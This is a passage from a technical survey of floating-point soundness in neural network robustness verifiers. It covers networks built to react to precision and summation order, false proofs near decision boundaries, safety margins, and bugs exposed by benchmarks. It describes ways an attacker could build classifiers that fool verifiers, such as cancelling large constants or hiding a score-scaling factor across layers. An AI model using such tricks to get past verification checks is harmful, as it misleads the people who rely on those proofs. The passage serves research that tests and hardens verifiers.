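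The negative results also assume that the environment allows every expression tree. Real libraries use far fewer. If a machine always uses one known tree, interval bounds computed along that tree in the same format are practically sound by Proposition 6.1. If it switches between a few known trees, a verifier can evaluate each neuron along all of them and keep the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound, though the computation grows with the number of trees. It is difficult to find out which trees a machine uses.

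The assumption is too narrow in another respect, because a tree with one rounding per addition doesn't describe a fused multiply-add or Winograd convolution. A verifier that covered every tree could still miss a result from a GPU that uses either of them.

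## Ten verifier configurations tested on networks that react to precision and order

To test the propositions on real software, Szász and colleagues made five altered versions of a digit classifier, whose predictions change when the number format or the order of addition changes. They ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these environment-triggered networks. Every configuration reported proofs for at least two networks on which a verifier covering every format and order would have proved nothing.

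### The classifier and the five sums

Wong and Kolter trained the original classifier in 2018 to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. It is small, with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters, a layer of 100 neurons and ReLU throughout. The evaluation of MIPVerify used the same network, and Zombori and colleagues also used it when they fooled that verifier.

Each altered version contains one extra sum of constants, which determines whether the network predicts as the original does or mislabels nearly every image. Because the terms are the same for every image, only the machine's arithmetic can change the result. As before, ω is the number at which adding 1 first has no effect, which is 2^24 in 32-bit arithmetic and 2^53 in 64-bit.

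The two Precision networks compute 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. One network changes its predictions when the result is 0 and the other when it is 1, so each works normally in one floating-point format and fails in the other.

The other three react to the order of addition. Order1 adds four copies of ω/4, then a 1, then four copies of −ω/4, and repeats this 15 times, for 135 terms in total. The exact sum is 15. In floating-point addition from left to right, the four quarters add up to ω, the 1 is lost to rounding, and the negative quarters bring the total back to 0. Any result other than 0 changes the predictions, and many orders give a nonzero result because a 1 can survive if it is added to a smaller partial sum.

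Order2 adds 512 copies of 1/256, then ω, then −ω. From left to right, the small numbers add up to 2 before ω is added, and the result is exactly 2. If ω comes in roughly the first half of the sum, the total so far is too small to change ω after rounding, and so is each later copy. The result is then 0, which changes the predictions.

Order3 replaces each 1/256 with a 1, so the left-to-right result is 512. As before, the predictions change only if the result is 0, but a 0 is now much harder to get. If −ω comes last, as a layer's bias usually does, every 1 has to be added to ω separately and rounded away, because two 1s added together first make a 2, which is not rounded away.

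| Network | Result from left to right | Exact value | Result that changes the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, changes in 32-bit | 0 in 32-bit, 1 in 64-bit | 1 | 0 |
| Precision, changes in 64-bit | 0 in 32-bit, 1 in 64-bit | 1 | 1 |
| Order1 | 0 | 15 | anything but 0 |
| Order2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Order3 | 512 | 512 | 0 |

In Order2, Order3 and the Precision network whose predictions change in 32-bit arithmetic, the exact value leaves the real-number model's predictions normal. A verifier can therefore be right that the real-number model is robust, and a proof that fails in deployment violates only practical soundness. In Order1 and the other Precision network, the exact value changes the predictions, so a proof of robustness is wrong about the real-number model too.

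### Accuracy in different deployments

Szász and colleagues first checked that the changes really happen when the networks run. The Precision networks did what their design predicts.

| Network | Accuracy in 32-bit | Accuracy in 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, changes in 32-bit | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Precision, changes in 64-bit | 98.11% | 0.11% |

The last 0.11 percent is 11 of the 10,000 test images. The original classifier gets these wrong, and the changed predictions happen to be right.

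The eight environments for the order networks were the combinations of library (PyTorch or Flux, which is written in the Julia language), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images).

| Library and hardware | Batch size | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 1 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, CPU | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 1 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
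| PyTorch, GPU | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 1 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 10 | 0.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 10 | 98.11% | 98.11% | 98.11% |

Order1 failed in five of the eight environments, and changing only the framework, the device or the number of images could switch the failure on or off. With one image, it failed in PyTorch on the CPU and in Flux on the GPU, but worked in Flux on the CPU. Going from one image to ten stopped the failure on both GPUs but caused it in Flux on the CPU. I doubt anyone could have predicted this pattern.

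On a GPU in PyTorch, the same network is 98.11 percent accurate when it processes images in batches of ten but 0.11 percent accurate when it processes them one at a time, so a developer who tests only in batches would miss the failure.

Order2 failed only in Flux on the GPU with a single image, and Order3 never failed. GPUs and vector instructions add many terms in parallel, so some of the 1s are almost always added to each other before they are added to ω, and the result then cannot be 0. A plain loop that started with ω would trigger the change, but none of the eight environments summed the terms that way.

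No entry in the table lies between 0.11 and 98.11 percent, so within each environment the sum must have fallen on the same side for practically every image. Szász and colleagues stress in their conference summary that a network's result might differ every time it runs. These accuracy figures support the weaker claim that results differ between environments, which is still enough to invalidate a proof.

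### The verifier results

Szász and colleagues ran the verifiers on the first 100 test images. They call a verifier "sound" on a network if its verified robust accuracy is 0 percent, so a single proof among the 100 images makes it "unsound". This standard is strict, but it follows from the accuracy tables. In an environment that triggers the change, the network mislabels nearly every unaltered image, so a correct verifier could prove robustness for almost none of them.

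A score of 0 percent is weaker evidence than the word "sound" suggests, because a verifier that returned "unknown" for every image would get the same score. DeepPoly and DeepZ don't search for counterexamples, so "unknown" is the best answer they can give here. The table below therefore uses "pass" and "fail" instead of "sound". The 64-bit configurations were tested on the Precision network that changes in 32-bit, and the 32-bit configuration on the one that changes in 64-bit. The last column shows results for the older network by Zombori and colleagues.

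| Verifier | Format and hardware | Bounding method | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 | Zombori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | 64-bit, CPU | intervals | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| MN-BaB | 64-bit, GPU | polyhedra | fail | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| β-CROWN | 32-bit, CPU | polyhedra | fail | pass | fail | fail | no 32-bit network |
| β-CROWN | 64-bit, CPU | polyhedra | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass |
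| β-CROWN | 64-bit, GPU | polyhedra | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| GCP-CROWN | 64-bit, CPU | polyhedra | fail | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| DeepPoly | 64-bit, CPU | polyhedra | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| RefinePoly | 64-bit, CPU | polyhedra | fail | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| DeepZ | 64-bit, CPU | zonotopes | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| RefineZono | 64-bit, CPU | zonotopes | fail | pass | pass | fail | Gurobi error |

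"Polyhedra" here means the linear lower and upper bounds that DeepPoly and CROWN use. All ten configurations give the same result on the four new tests, except on Order2.

### Precision and hardware

The Precision sum involves no rounding in 64-bit arithmetic, so neither outward rounding nor DeepZ's 64-bit error terms bring a bound close to the 0 that a 32-bit machine computes. The nine 64-bit configurations therefore produce proofs that hold for the real-number model and for a 64-bit deployment. In 32-bit arithmetic, PyTorch's default, the same network classifies 0.11 percent of images correctly.

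Verifying in 64-bit and deploying in 32-bit is common, so only the network is unusual in this test. DeepZ could have passed if its error terms had been those of a 32-bit network, because its interval would then have contained 0.

β-CROWN's failure in 32-bit is worse than the others, although the table gives it the same label. The exact value of the sum is 1, and the test network changes behaviour at that value, so the real-number model mislabels nearly every image. β-CROWN still reported proofs because its 32-bit arithmetic gives 0 for the sum. Rounding outwards would have kept the exact value inside its bounds, but β-CROWN doesn't do this. This entry is therefore evidence against theoretical soundness, while the other nine in the column concern only practical soundness.

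β-CROWN is also the only verifier that appears in more than one configuration. Its results on the four new tests are the same in 32-bit on a CPU, in 64-bit on a CPU and in 64-bit on a GPU. For a deployed network, a move from CPU to GPU could decide whether Order1 worked, but moving the verifier made no difference to these verdicts. One program is a thin basis for a general rule, however. MN-BaB, the other verifier that ran on a GPU, has no CPU run to compare with.

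### Why every configuration passed Order1

An interval calculation by hand shows why Order1 is easy for a verifier that rounds outwards. In each of the 15 blocks, adding 1 to ω leaves the lower end unchanged and raises the upper end by 2. The subtractions are exact, so the final interval is [0, 30]. It contains both 0 and non-zero values, so the verifier has to allow for both kinds of prediction. Szász and colleagues likewise say that verifiers pass because bounds computed in the default order cover the changed output.

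Outward rounding can't explain every pass, because the CROWN programs don't use it. If β-CROWN added the terms from left to right and rounded to nearest, it would get exactly 0 and detect only normal predictions.

It is more likely that β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN passed because their own arithmetic triggers the change. Both run on PyTorch, where Order1 failed on the CPU at both batch sizes and on the GPU with a single image. If this explanation is right, their passes are not evidence that their bounds are good.

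Order1 is also the only order network whose real-number model is faulty, so a theoretically sound verifier must pass the test on it, whatever machine the network runs on. On Order2 and Order3, a verifier can analyze the real-number model correctly and still fail.

### Order2 and the width of the intervals

Six configurations fail Order2, and their proofs are false for an environment that Szász and colleagues ran, Flux on a GPU with one image. The four that pass, DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono, all belong to ERAN, whose programs make some allowance for rounding. The type of bound doesn't separate the two groups, since two of the seven polyhedra configurations pass and five fail.

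Szász and colleagues guess that the passes could come from wider intervals, and possibly also from a non-default order of addition. The calculation below checks the first guess using the published formula for Miné's error terms. Nobody measured these intervals in the programs themselves.

If a 64-bit verifier adds the terms of Order2 from left to right, the 512 small numbers sum to 2 with negligible error. When the verifier adds ω, the formula moves each end of the interval outwards by 2^-52 × 2^53 = 2. Subtracting ω then involves two numbers about as large as ω, so the formula moves each end by another 4. The interval now extends about 6 on each side of 2, from about −4 to 8, and outward rounding widens it slightly more. It contains 0, so the verifier passes.

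In Order3 the same two steps add about 6 on each side, but the sum starts from 512. The interval is roughly [506, 518], or a little wider with outward rounding. It does not come close to containing 0, so the verifier fails, as all four did.

This accounts for DeepZ and RefineZono. DeepPoly is less clear, because its original paper describes only outward rounding, which gives exactly [2, 2] in the default order. Murray briefly mentions per-operation rounding terms in DeepPoly, so the program may well widen its intervals in a similar way.

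A different order of addition would also explain the results. If −ω comes last, ω can stand in any of 513 places among the other terms. With outward rounding alone, 512 of those places give Order2 an interval that contains 0, and only the default place, after all the small numbers, misses it. For Order3 the interval contains 0 only if ω is first or second. (If ω is first, both networks get the interval [0, 1,024], although the exact values are 2 and 512.)

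The results in the table are consistent with both explanations. In either case, the four verifiers pass for reasons that have little to do with the environment in which Order2 fails, and Szász and colleagues call these successes lucky accidents.

### Is Order3 a fair test?

All ten configurations fail on Order3, although their proofs hold for the real-number model and the network kept its full accuracy in all eight environments. Szász and colleagues count these proofs as failures because some permissible order gives 0. They argue that nobody can reliably list the orders a complex environment might use, so a practically sound verifier should account for all of them.

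The importance of this result depends on what a verifier's developers claim. Singh and colleagues wrote that DeepZ accounts for floating-point addition not being associative, and Order3 is a counterexample to that claim. Order3 is a weaker objection to β-CROWN, whose soundness theorem concerns exact arithmetic, and weaker still for a user with one machine whose order of addition is known.

A verifier could pass this test. The any-order error bound that Murray uses allows an error of just over 1,000 for this sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which is more than enough to cover the difference between 512 and 0.

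The Precision column gives evidence of failures observed in a running network for all ten configurations, and the Order2 column does so for six. The Order3 column supports the theoretical point about orders that no one has yet seen a library use.

### The older network and the solver errors

The network by Zombori and colleagues exposes rounding errors in the verifier's optimisation. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly fail on it, and Szász and colleagues say that only verifiers that use some form of optimisation are vulnerable. RefinePoly is the most informative case because it starts from DeepPoly's bounds and then calls a solver, while DeepPoly by itself passes. On the four new networks the two verifiers have identical results, so the solver made no difference there.

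Having a solver somewhere in the program does not guarantee a failure. GCP-CROWN gets its cutting planes from one and still passes.

RefineZono returned no verdict on this network because Gurobi stopped with an error, and solver errors also ended some other runs. These errors need careful interpretation because a verifier that crashes proves nothing and would therefore pass the test.

### How far the results carry

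The experiment uses a single small classifier, and anyone who listed its weights would notice the added ones, because ω is about nine quadrillion in 64-bit arithmetic. As with the network that MIPVerify wrongly verified, the results show that false proofs exist, but not how often they occur in ordinarily trained networks.

Format and order are also only two parts of a deployment environment. Murray found that TensorFlow, in 32-bit and 64-bit formats, replaces results extremely close to zero with zero. There is no supported way to turn this off. None of the five networks reacts to it, so a verifier that passed all of them could still be wrong about a network running in TensorFlow.

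Ten configurations are too few to support Szász's conclusion, in slides from May 2025, that no existing neural network verifier is floating-point sound. The tests left out PyRAT, whose developers claim only that it covers the real-number model, so a failure on the Precision network would not contradict that claim. The tests also left out GPUPoly, whose developers claim that it covers every order. Its published rounding steps suggest that it would fail too, because they give a lower bound of about 510 for Order3 in 64-bit arithmetic if the program adds the 1s first. This is a prediction from a description of the code, and running GPUPoly would be better evidence.

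The paper was a spotlight at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, but no one appears to have published a replication or reply. Later papers mostly cite it as a warning. Manino and colleagues cite it for the point that rounding differences can be large enough to invalidate many verifiers' proofs. Murray cites it when conceding that a mismatch between the assumed and actual arithmetic undermines any verifier, including Murray's own.

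Two more recent experiments address the same question with different tests. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* reports wrong results from several verifiers in preliminary runs on a competition benchmark, whose networks were not built to react to their environment. Murray's experiment with large biases is closer in design because it also relies on large numbers that cancel, but it varies the image and keeps the environment fixed.

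## Wrong robustness claims near the decision boundary

Szász and colleagues altered their networks so that rounding would change the predictions. Verifiers have also reported false proofs for networks with unaltered weights, but so far only when someone carefully chose the image or the distance. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its two highest scores tie. Rounding can change the label of an input extremely close to this boundary, so a proof is most at risk of being false when the boundary almost touches the region the verifier checks.

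### Images that barely pass

Jia and Rinard's *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Static Analysis Symposium, 2021) was the first systematic search for such failures. They tested MIPVerify on two small convolutional networks, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Both networks had ordinary weights, produced by training them to resist small changes to the input. The digit network was provably robust on 94.63 percent of test images for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and the photograph network on 44.73 percent for changes of up to 2/255.

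Practically every network has images that barely pass. In exact arithmetic, the smallest margin in the region around an image changes continuously as the image changes. If this margin is positive for one image and negative for another, some image in between must have a smallest margin of, say, 0.0000001. Jia and Rinard prove that such images exist for any continuous network that robustly assigns some input to a class but does not assign every input to that class.

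To find these images, they darkened a test image by multiplying every pixel by the same factor, and used binary search to find a factor at which MIPVerify could barely prove robustness. They then looked for the weakest point in the region around the darkened image by raising the margin MIPVerify had to prove until the proof failed and it returned an input below that margin. In exact arithmetic, the network should still label that input correctly, but by a tiny margin. Next, they ran the actual 32-bit network on the input and randomly changed small patches of pixels by up to 2 × 10^-7 at a time. They kept each change that lowered the margin, and stopped after 1,000 rounds.

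Random changes work here because rounding errors look like noise at this scale. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to 10^-6, the scores jumped irregularly. No ReLU switched on or off, so in exact arithmetic the scores would have followed a straight line.

The noise depends on how the software computes a convolution, so they searched separately for each of five implementations available in PyTorch. Using 32 images from each of two datasets, they ran 320 searches, of which 82 found a counterexample to a proof.

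| Convolution method | Digits (of 32) | Colour photographs (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, CPU | 2 | 16 |
| PyTorch's default, CPU | 3 | 12 |
| Matrix multiplication, GPU | 1 | 7 |
| Implicit matrix multiplication, GPU | 3 | 6 |
| Winograd, GPU | 7 | 25 |

Winograd convolution did worst on both datasets, as expected from its larger rounding errors. The photographs produced about four times as many counterexamples as the digits, possibly because their three colour channels make the sums in the first layer three times as long.

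The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the running network's margin was below 8.3 × 10^-7 before the random changes began. In 18 of these, the network already gave the wrong label, so the search needed no random changes. Most searches started from a larger margin, either because MIPVerify had run out of time or because its arithmetic differed too much from the network's. The number of successes, 82, therefore depends partly on MIPVerify's speed and does not measure how often MIPVerify is wrong about an ordinary image.

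The counterexamples show a failure of practical soundness. MIPVerify's solver computes in 64-bit arithmetic, while the networks ran in 32-bit. Szász and colleagues argue that the method for finding these counterexamples works only when the two precisions differ. That is probably true of this particular search, although even at the same precision, adding numbers in different orders would leave a smaller gap between the solver's results and the network's.

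### Unaltered images at a chosen distance

Each of these counterexamples is close to a darkened copy of a test image. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, instead used unaltered images and chose the distance. They moved a digit image towards the decision boundary in steps of 10^-5 until its label changed, and measured the Euclidean distance it had moved. Then they asked a verifier whether the original image was robust at that distance. The answer should always be no, because they already had a counterexample.

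On an ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons, a mixed-integer verifier that uses Gurobi reported a proof for 1,531 of 9,671 images. Some of those proofs may be correct, although the result looks much worse than Jia and Rinard's. Jin and colleagues computed the distance to each counterexample in floating point, which can round it down and leave the counterexample just outside the region. They tested this effect on 45 linear classifiers, one for each pair of digits. With the distance computed in floating point, the attack succeeded on up to 23.24 percent of a classifier's images. With a guaranteed upper bound on the distance, the highest rate was 0.16 percent. They did not repeat the stricter test on neural networks. Gurobi's tolerances could also account for some of the wrong proofs, since they are larger than most 64-bit rounding errors.

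The violations can be extremely small. For one image of the digit 1, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed safe distance was 333.6087764918925, but Jin and colleagues found an image at distance 333.6087764918924 that the classifier labelled as a 0. The safe distance for a linear classifier is calculated with an exact formula, so the result includes no margin for even an error in the last digit.

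### Loose bounds as accidental protection

Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN on their digit images. It proved 29 of the 32 original images robust and none of the 32 darkened ones, while MIPVerify reported proofs for all 64.

CROWN's loose bounds prevented wrong robustness claims here. The true minimum for a darkened image is almost zero, so the slack makes CROWN's lower bound clearly negative and CROWN returns "unknown".

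On this network, the protection prevented only three proofs out of 32, but it can prevent far more, as the earlier comparison of CROWN with β-CROWN showed. The slack also varies between inputs and networks, and nobody designed it to exceed the rounding error. It disappears when every ReLU in the region is always on or always off, because CROWN then has nothing to approximate.

Jin and colleagues tested β-CROWN on a network that comes close to this case. The network distinguishes 0s from 1s with a single hidden neuron, whose weights and bias were kept positive during training. Because pixel values are never negative, the neuron is on for every image and the network behaves like a linear function. β-CROWN reported proofs for 53 of the 2,078 images for which Jin and colleagues had a counterexample. The same doubt about the measured distance applies, and a result on such a tiny network is weak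 evidence about larger ones.

### A network that fools CROWN

Jia and Rinard deliberately built a network whose two classes have almost equal scores throughout a region around one input. It passes a 13-by-13 image through a convolution and two layers of 16 neurons, all with random weights. They chose the biases so that every ReLU in these layers is always on in that region. The next layer is a single neuron u, whose bias is as large as it can be without u switching on there. The class scores are u and 10^-7. In exact arithmetic, u is 0 throughout the region, so the second class always wins by 10^-7.

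CROWN proved that u never switches on and reported the network as robust. Jia and Rinard then searched near the point in the region where u comes closest to switching on. For each of the five convolution methods, they found inputs at which rounding pushed u above 10^-7, so the running network chose the first class.

They trace the failure to a common shortcut in verifiers. If a ReLU is always on, it changes nothing, so a verifier can merge the layers on either side by multiplying their weights. This leaves fewer ReLUs to handle and makes verification much faster. The merged layer computes the same function in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network computes the layers one at a time and rounds after each step.

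Suppose, for example, one layer computes h = x + 2^24 and the next computes h − 2^24. Merging them cancels the two constants and leaves x, so an input of 1 gives 1. A 32-bit network that runs the layers separately rounds 1 + 2^24 to 2^24 in the first layer and outputs 0. In Jia and Rinard's network, the numbers are of ordinary size and the rounding error is tiny, but the winning margin is tiny too.

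A margin of 10^-7 would look suspicious to anyone who inspected the scores. Jia and Rinard point out that a final layer can multiply both scores by 10^7 and limit them to the range from −2 to 2. The scores then look normal, and the rounding error grows to about the size of a normal score. An attacker could hide this factor by spreading it over several layers that each multiply by 10.

### False proofs from a loose certifier

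CROWN's slack disappeared in a network without active approximations. The exact-fraction certifier by Tobler and colleagues is instead loose because its limit on how fast a margin can change, L, has to hold everywhere in the input space. It certifies an image with margin m at distance ε if m > Lε. Around most images the margin changes more slowly than L allows, and this difference might absorb the deployed network's rounding errors.

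Murray found false robustness proofs near the decision boundary, even on networks with ordinary training. Murray started from a test image and used an existing attack to find a nearby input with a different label. Binary search along the line between the two then found a point x′ just past where the network's label changes when run. Moving away from x′, Murray looked for the furthest point x that still passed certification for a radius equal to its distance from x′. This produced 30 counterexamples for each of three image classifiers in each of three number formats. Murray rechecked every distance and certificate in exact arithmetic.

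A short calculation explains why the looseness fails close to the boundary. Let ρ be the largest rounding error in a margin, and let g be the average rate at which the real-number margin falls between x and x′. The certificate requires a computed margin above Lε at x, while the changed label requires a computed margin of at most zero at x′. Each computed margin can be wrong by ρ, so the real-number margin must fall by more than Lε − 2ρ between the two points. It falls by gε, so a false proof requires

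(L − g)ε < 2ρ, or ε < 2ρ/(L − g).

The protection from a loose L is therefore proportional to the distance, but the rounding error hardly changes as the distance shrinks. If L is 4, g is 1 and ρ is 10^-6, false proofs are possible only at distances below about 7 × 10^-7.

The formula also suggests that the distances should grow with the unit roundoff, and Murray's results fit this closely.

| Format | Unit roundoff | Distances at which Murray found false proofs |
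|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.1 × 10^-16 | 1 × 10^-16 to 5 × 10^-15 |
| 32-bit | 6.0 × 10^-8 | 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6 |
| float16 | 4.9 × 10^-4 | 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3 |

In every format, the distances are between roughly 1 and 45 times the unit roundoff. The 32-bit distances are negligible in practice. The largest float16 distance, however, is 3 percent of the usual evaluation distance for digits (0.3) and 6 percent of the one used for colour photographs (0.141), so the false proofs are starting to matter. An earlier version of Murray's paper also tested bfloat16 and called the distances at low precision semantically meaningful, but the latest version gives no bfloat16 figures. If the pattern in the table continued, the bfloat16 distances would reach about 0.1, close to the evaluation distance for photographs.

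Murray's second search found no false proofs at the usual distances in 32-bit arithmetic. It covered about 22,500 certified test images and made five attempts on each, following the gradient for 200 steps and rounding every candidate to a valid 8-bit image. This is the best evidence so far about ordinary networks on ordinary inputs, but it covers only one unusually loose method. A tighter verifier would have less protection against false proofs because it proves more images that are close to the limit.

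With the same L and g as before, a false proof at a distance of 0.3 would need a rounding error above 0.45, about half a million times 10^-6. Training is unlikely to produce errors this large, but biases of one to four million produced them in Murray's altered networks.

### Does a safety margin help?

Since most of these failures involve tiny quantities, an obvious remedy is to verify a slightly stronger property than the one claimed. For example, a user could verify a network for ε = 0.1 but claim robustness only for ε = 0.09999, or accept a proof only if the lower bound on the margin exceeds a threshold τ.

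The threshold is easier to justify. If rounding lowers the deployed network's margin by at most ρ, and the verifier's computed bound is at most σ above the true minimum, then any computed bound above ρ + σ guarantees a positive margin in the deployed network. With ordinary weights in 32-bit arithmetic, both errors are probably far below 0.001, so a threshold of 0.001 should rule out few proofs. In Jia and Rinard's experiment, the largest starting margin that their search overcame was 3.2 × 10^-4. That figure probably overstates the rounding error, because repeated changes to the pixels can also lower the real-number margin.

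Verifying a larger distance than the one claimed works less reliably. A proof that the margin is positive everywhere within 0.1 does not show how large it is within 0.09999. If the margin is a nearly constant 10^-9 throughout the region, the extra distance gains nothing. The extra distance helps when the margin falls steadily towards the edge. If the margin falls by 1 per unit of distance, claiming 0.00001 less distance adds 0.00001 of margin, which is probably enough in 32-bit arithmetic but much too little in float16.

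Jia and Rinard accept that such remedies are appealing but argue that they guarantee nothing, because the user is guessing ρ and σ and can be badly wrong. Multiplying a network's scores by 10^7 also multiplies their rounding errors, so no fixed τ is large enough for every network. No margin accounts for another error they mention, in which MIPVerify returned NaN, the floating-point code for an undefined result, on networks with some of their weights removed.

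Jin and colleagues make the same objection to subtracting a constant from the safe distance. They describe a linear classifier with weights of 3.3 × 10^-9 and with inputs and a bias of 3.3 × 10^9. The rounding error in its safe distance can reach about 1,000, so subtracting 0.1 is not enough. The example doesn't rule out subtracting a percentage, however, because the safe distance is more than 10^16 and even a tiny percentage of that would cover the error.

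Murray's altered networks are a better argument against proportional margins. The large biases cancel before they reach the scores and leave L unchanged, so the growth in rounding error can't be seen in either the scores or L. With the networks by Szász and colleagues, the builder can also choose how the predictions change. No margin based on the size of the scores or the distance would reliably catch this.

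A margin is therefore a sensible precaution for developers who trained the network themselves and run it in 32-bit arithmetic. But it offers little protection to someone using a verifier to decide whether to accept a stranger's network, which is one of the uses Jia and Rinard have in mind.

A guarantee requires a margin based on a proved bound on the errors for the particular network, input region and deployment environment. Jin and colleagues replaced the constant with outward-rounded intervals when computing the safe distance, and their attack's success rate on random linear classifiers fell from about 50 percent to zero. These intervals bound the error in the verifier's calculation, but not the deployed network's own errors. Jia and Rinard call a tight bound that covers both "extremely challenging". Murray's corrected certifier subtracts a proved bound on the deployed network's error from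 the margin before it certifies an image.

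## Telling rounding errors from software bugs in benchmarks and competitions

A verifier can give a wrong answer on a benchmark for three reasons. Rounding may have moved a bound past the true value. A bug may keep the program from carrying out its algorithm correctly. Or the verifier and whoever checks its answer may use different criteria for a counterexample; for instance, only one may accept an input that lies 0.00000001 outside the permitted region.

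Repeating the calculation in exact arithmetic would distinguish rounding errors from bugs, because it removes only the rounding errors. Few verifiers can do this, so the size of the error is often the best clue. If someone finds an input where a supposedly robust 32-bit network has a margin of −0.01, a bug is the likely cause, since ordinary weights rarely produce rounding errors that large. If the margin is −0.0000001, the cause could be either rounding or a bug. Size doesn't help for networks with enormous weights that cancel, because their rounding errors can be large too.

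### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Most benchmarks have no known answers. If one verifier reports a proof, the others time out and no attack finds a counterexample, nobody can tell whether the proof is right. This happened in 2023 at VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition. The verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. No participant found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

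*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes this case and offers a remedy, which is to train networks to contain counterexamples that attacks miss. The benchmark has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, plus 260 ordinary problems so that developers can't assume every property is false. The inputs are random lists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers. For each hidden counterexample, the researchers pick a random point near a corner of the region around an input and train the network to mislabel it, while also training it to correctly label any points that attacks find.

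A large lead for the wrong class makes the planted point easier for attacks to find, so the training stops increasing the lead once it reaches 0.01. The training also uses attack results from the last 300 rounds, because a network trained only on the latest results tends to forget the earlier ones. In tests on four networks, training on the latest results alone produced no hidden counterexamples.

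The counterexamples have to be hidden because many verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, start with an attack, and if the attack finds a counterexample, the verifier's bounds go untested. Zhou and colleagues kept only counterexamples that two strong attacks failed to find, one of which took 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points.

### The bugs it exposed

Any proof for a problem with a hidden counterexample is false. The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from the published percentages. The ranges for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, another branch-and-bound verifier, cover two settings, splitting neurons and splitting the input region.

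| Networks | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With average pooling | 20 | 7 to 10 | 4 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With tanh | 18 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 20 | 0 | 0 | 19 | not supported | not supported |
| All others | 148 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from the auto_LiRPA library, which mishandled average pooling. An average pooling layer averages the values in a small window, then moves the window along by a step called the stride. auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the stride equalled the window's width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when the two differed. This was a programming bug, since the bounds would have been equally wrong in exact arithmetic. The library's developers used these test cases to help fix it, and both verifiers have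 adopted the fix.

Checking verifiers against each other can also miss bugs in code they share. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on false proofs because they ran the same faulty library code, so their agreement was not independent evidence.

The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown. Its developers suspect a bug in how it interacts with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine. Rounding or solver tolerances could have contributed, but nobody has shown that they did. The 2024 version gave no false proofs on the tanh networks, but it also proved none of the ordinary tanh problems, so this doesn't show that the developers fixed the fault.

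Several other zeros in the table are equally weak evidence. PyRAT and both versions of Marabou proved nothing on the ordinary average-pooling problems, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved nothing on the ordinary tanh and transformer problems.

Manino and colleagues also relied on known answers when they tested general-purpose software verifiers on neural network code. Most of the wrong verdicts were false alarms. CBMC and Pinaka reported 203 violations that didn't exist, while PeSCo wrongly reported 10 programs as safe. Manino and colleagues caution that some of the correct verdicts may have been right by chance.

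### When two contradictory answers both count

VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and −150 for an incorrect one, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. Since the organisers usually don't know the right answer, they require a tool that reports a violation to supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, every tool that reported a proof is wrong. If no tool supplies a valid one, the proofs count as correct.

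The result therefore depends on what makes a counterexample valid, and rounding complicates this. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, Wu (2025) told participants that, while preparing the report, the organisers had found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers decided to publish two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a small tolerance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* notes that NNV and nnenum, in fifth and sixth place, swap positions under its alternative scoring.

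A tolerance can make two contradictory answers both count as correct. Suppose the smallest output of f in the region is 0.00005. The property f(x) ≥ 0 is then true, and one verifier proves it. Another verifier returns the input where the output is 0.00005 as a counterexample, and a judge who allows an error of 0.0001 accepts it. A tolerance on the input has a similar effect, because the judge then accepts counterexamples slightly outside the region the verifiers had to check.

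For 2026, Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter procedure. The input must lie inside the region exactly. The organisers then run the network on it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU, and ignore any output the tool reported.

| Submitted input | Output in ONNX Runtime | Score for the tool | Effect on tools that reported a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside the region | violates the property exactly | 10 | −150 |
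| inside the region | violates it only if an error of up to 10^-4 is allowed | 10 | none |
| any other case | any other case | −150 | none |

Under the rule in the middle row, contradictory answers can still both earn points, but a counterexample that is valid only within the tolerance can no longer cause another tool's proof to be scored as an error.

The new rules use ONNX Runtime on a CPU to settle every disputed proof, which favours practical soundness for one deployment environment. A verifier can prove a true statement about the real-number model and still lose 150 points if rounding in ONNX Runtime pushes an output just below zero. The organisers acknowledge that the reference run also involves rounding, so it may differ from the real-number results that many verifiers assume. They write that fixing the software makes results reproducible but "cannot provide an implementation-independent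 notion of validity for such borderline cases".

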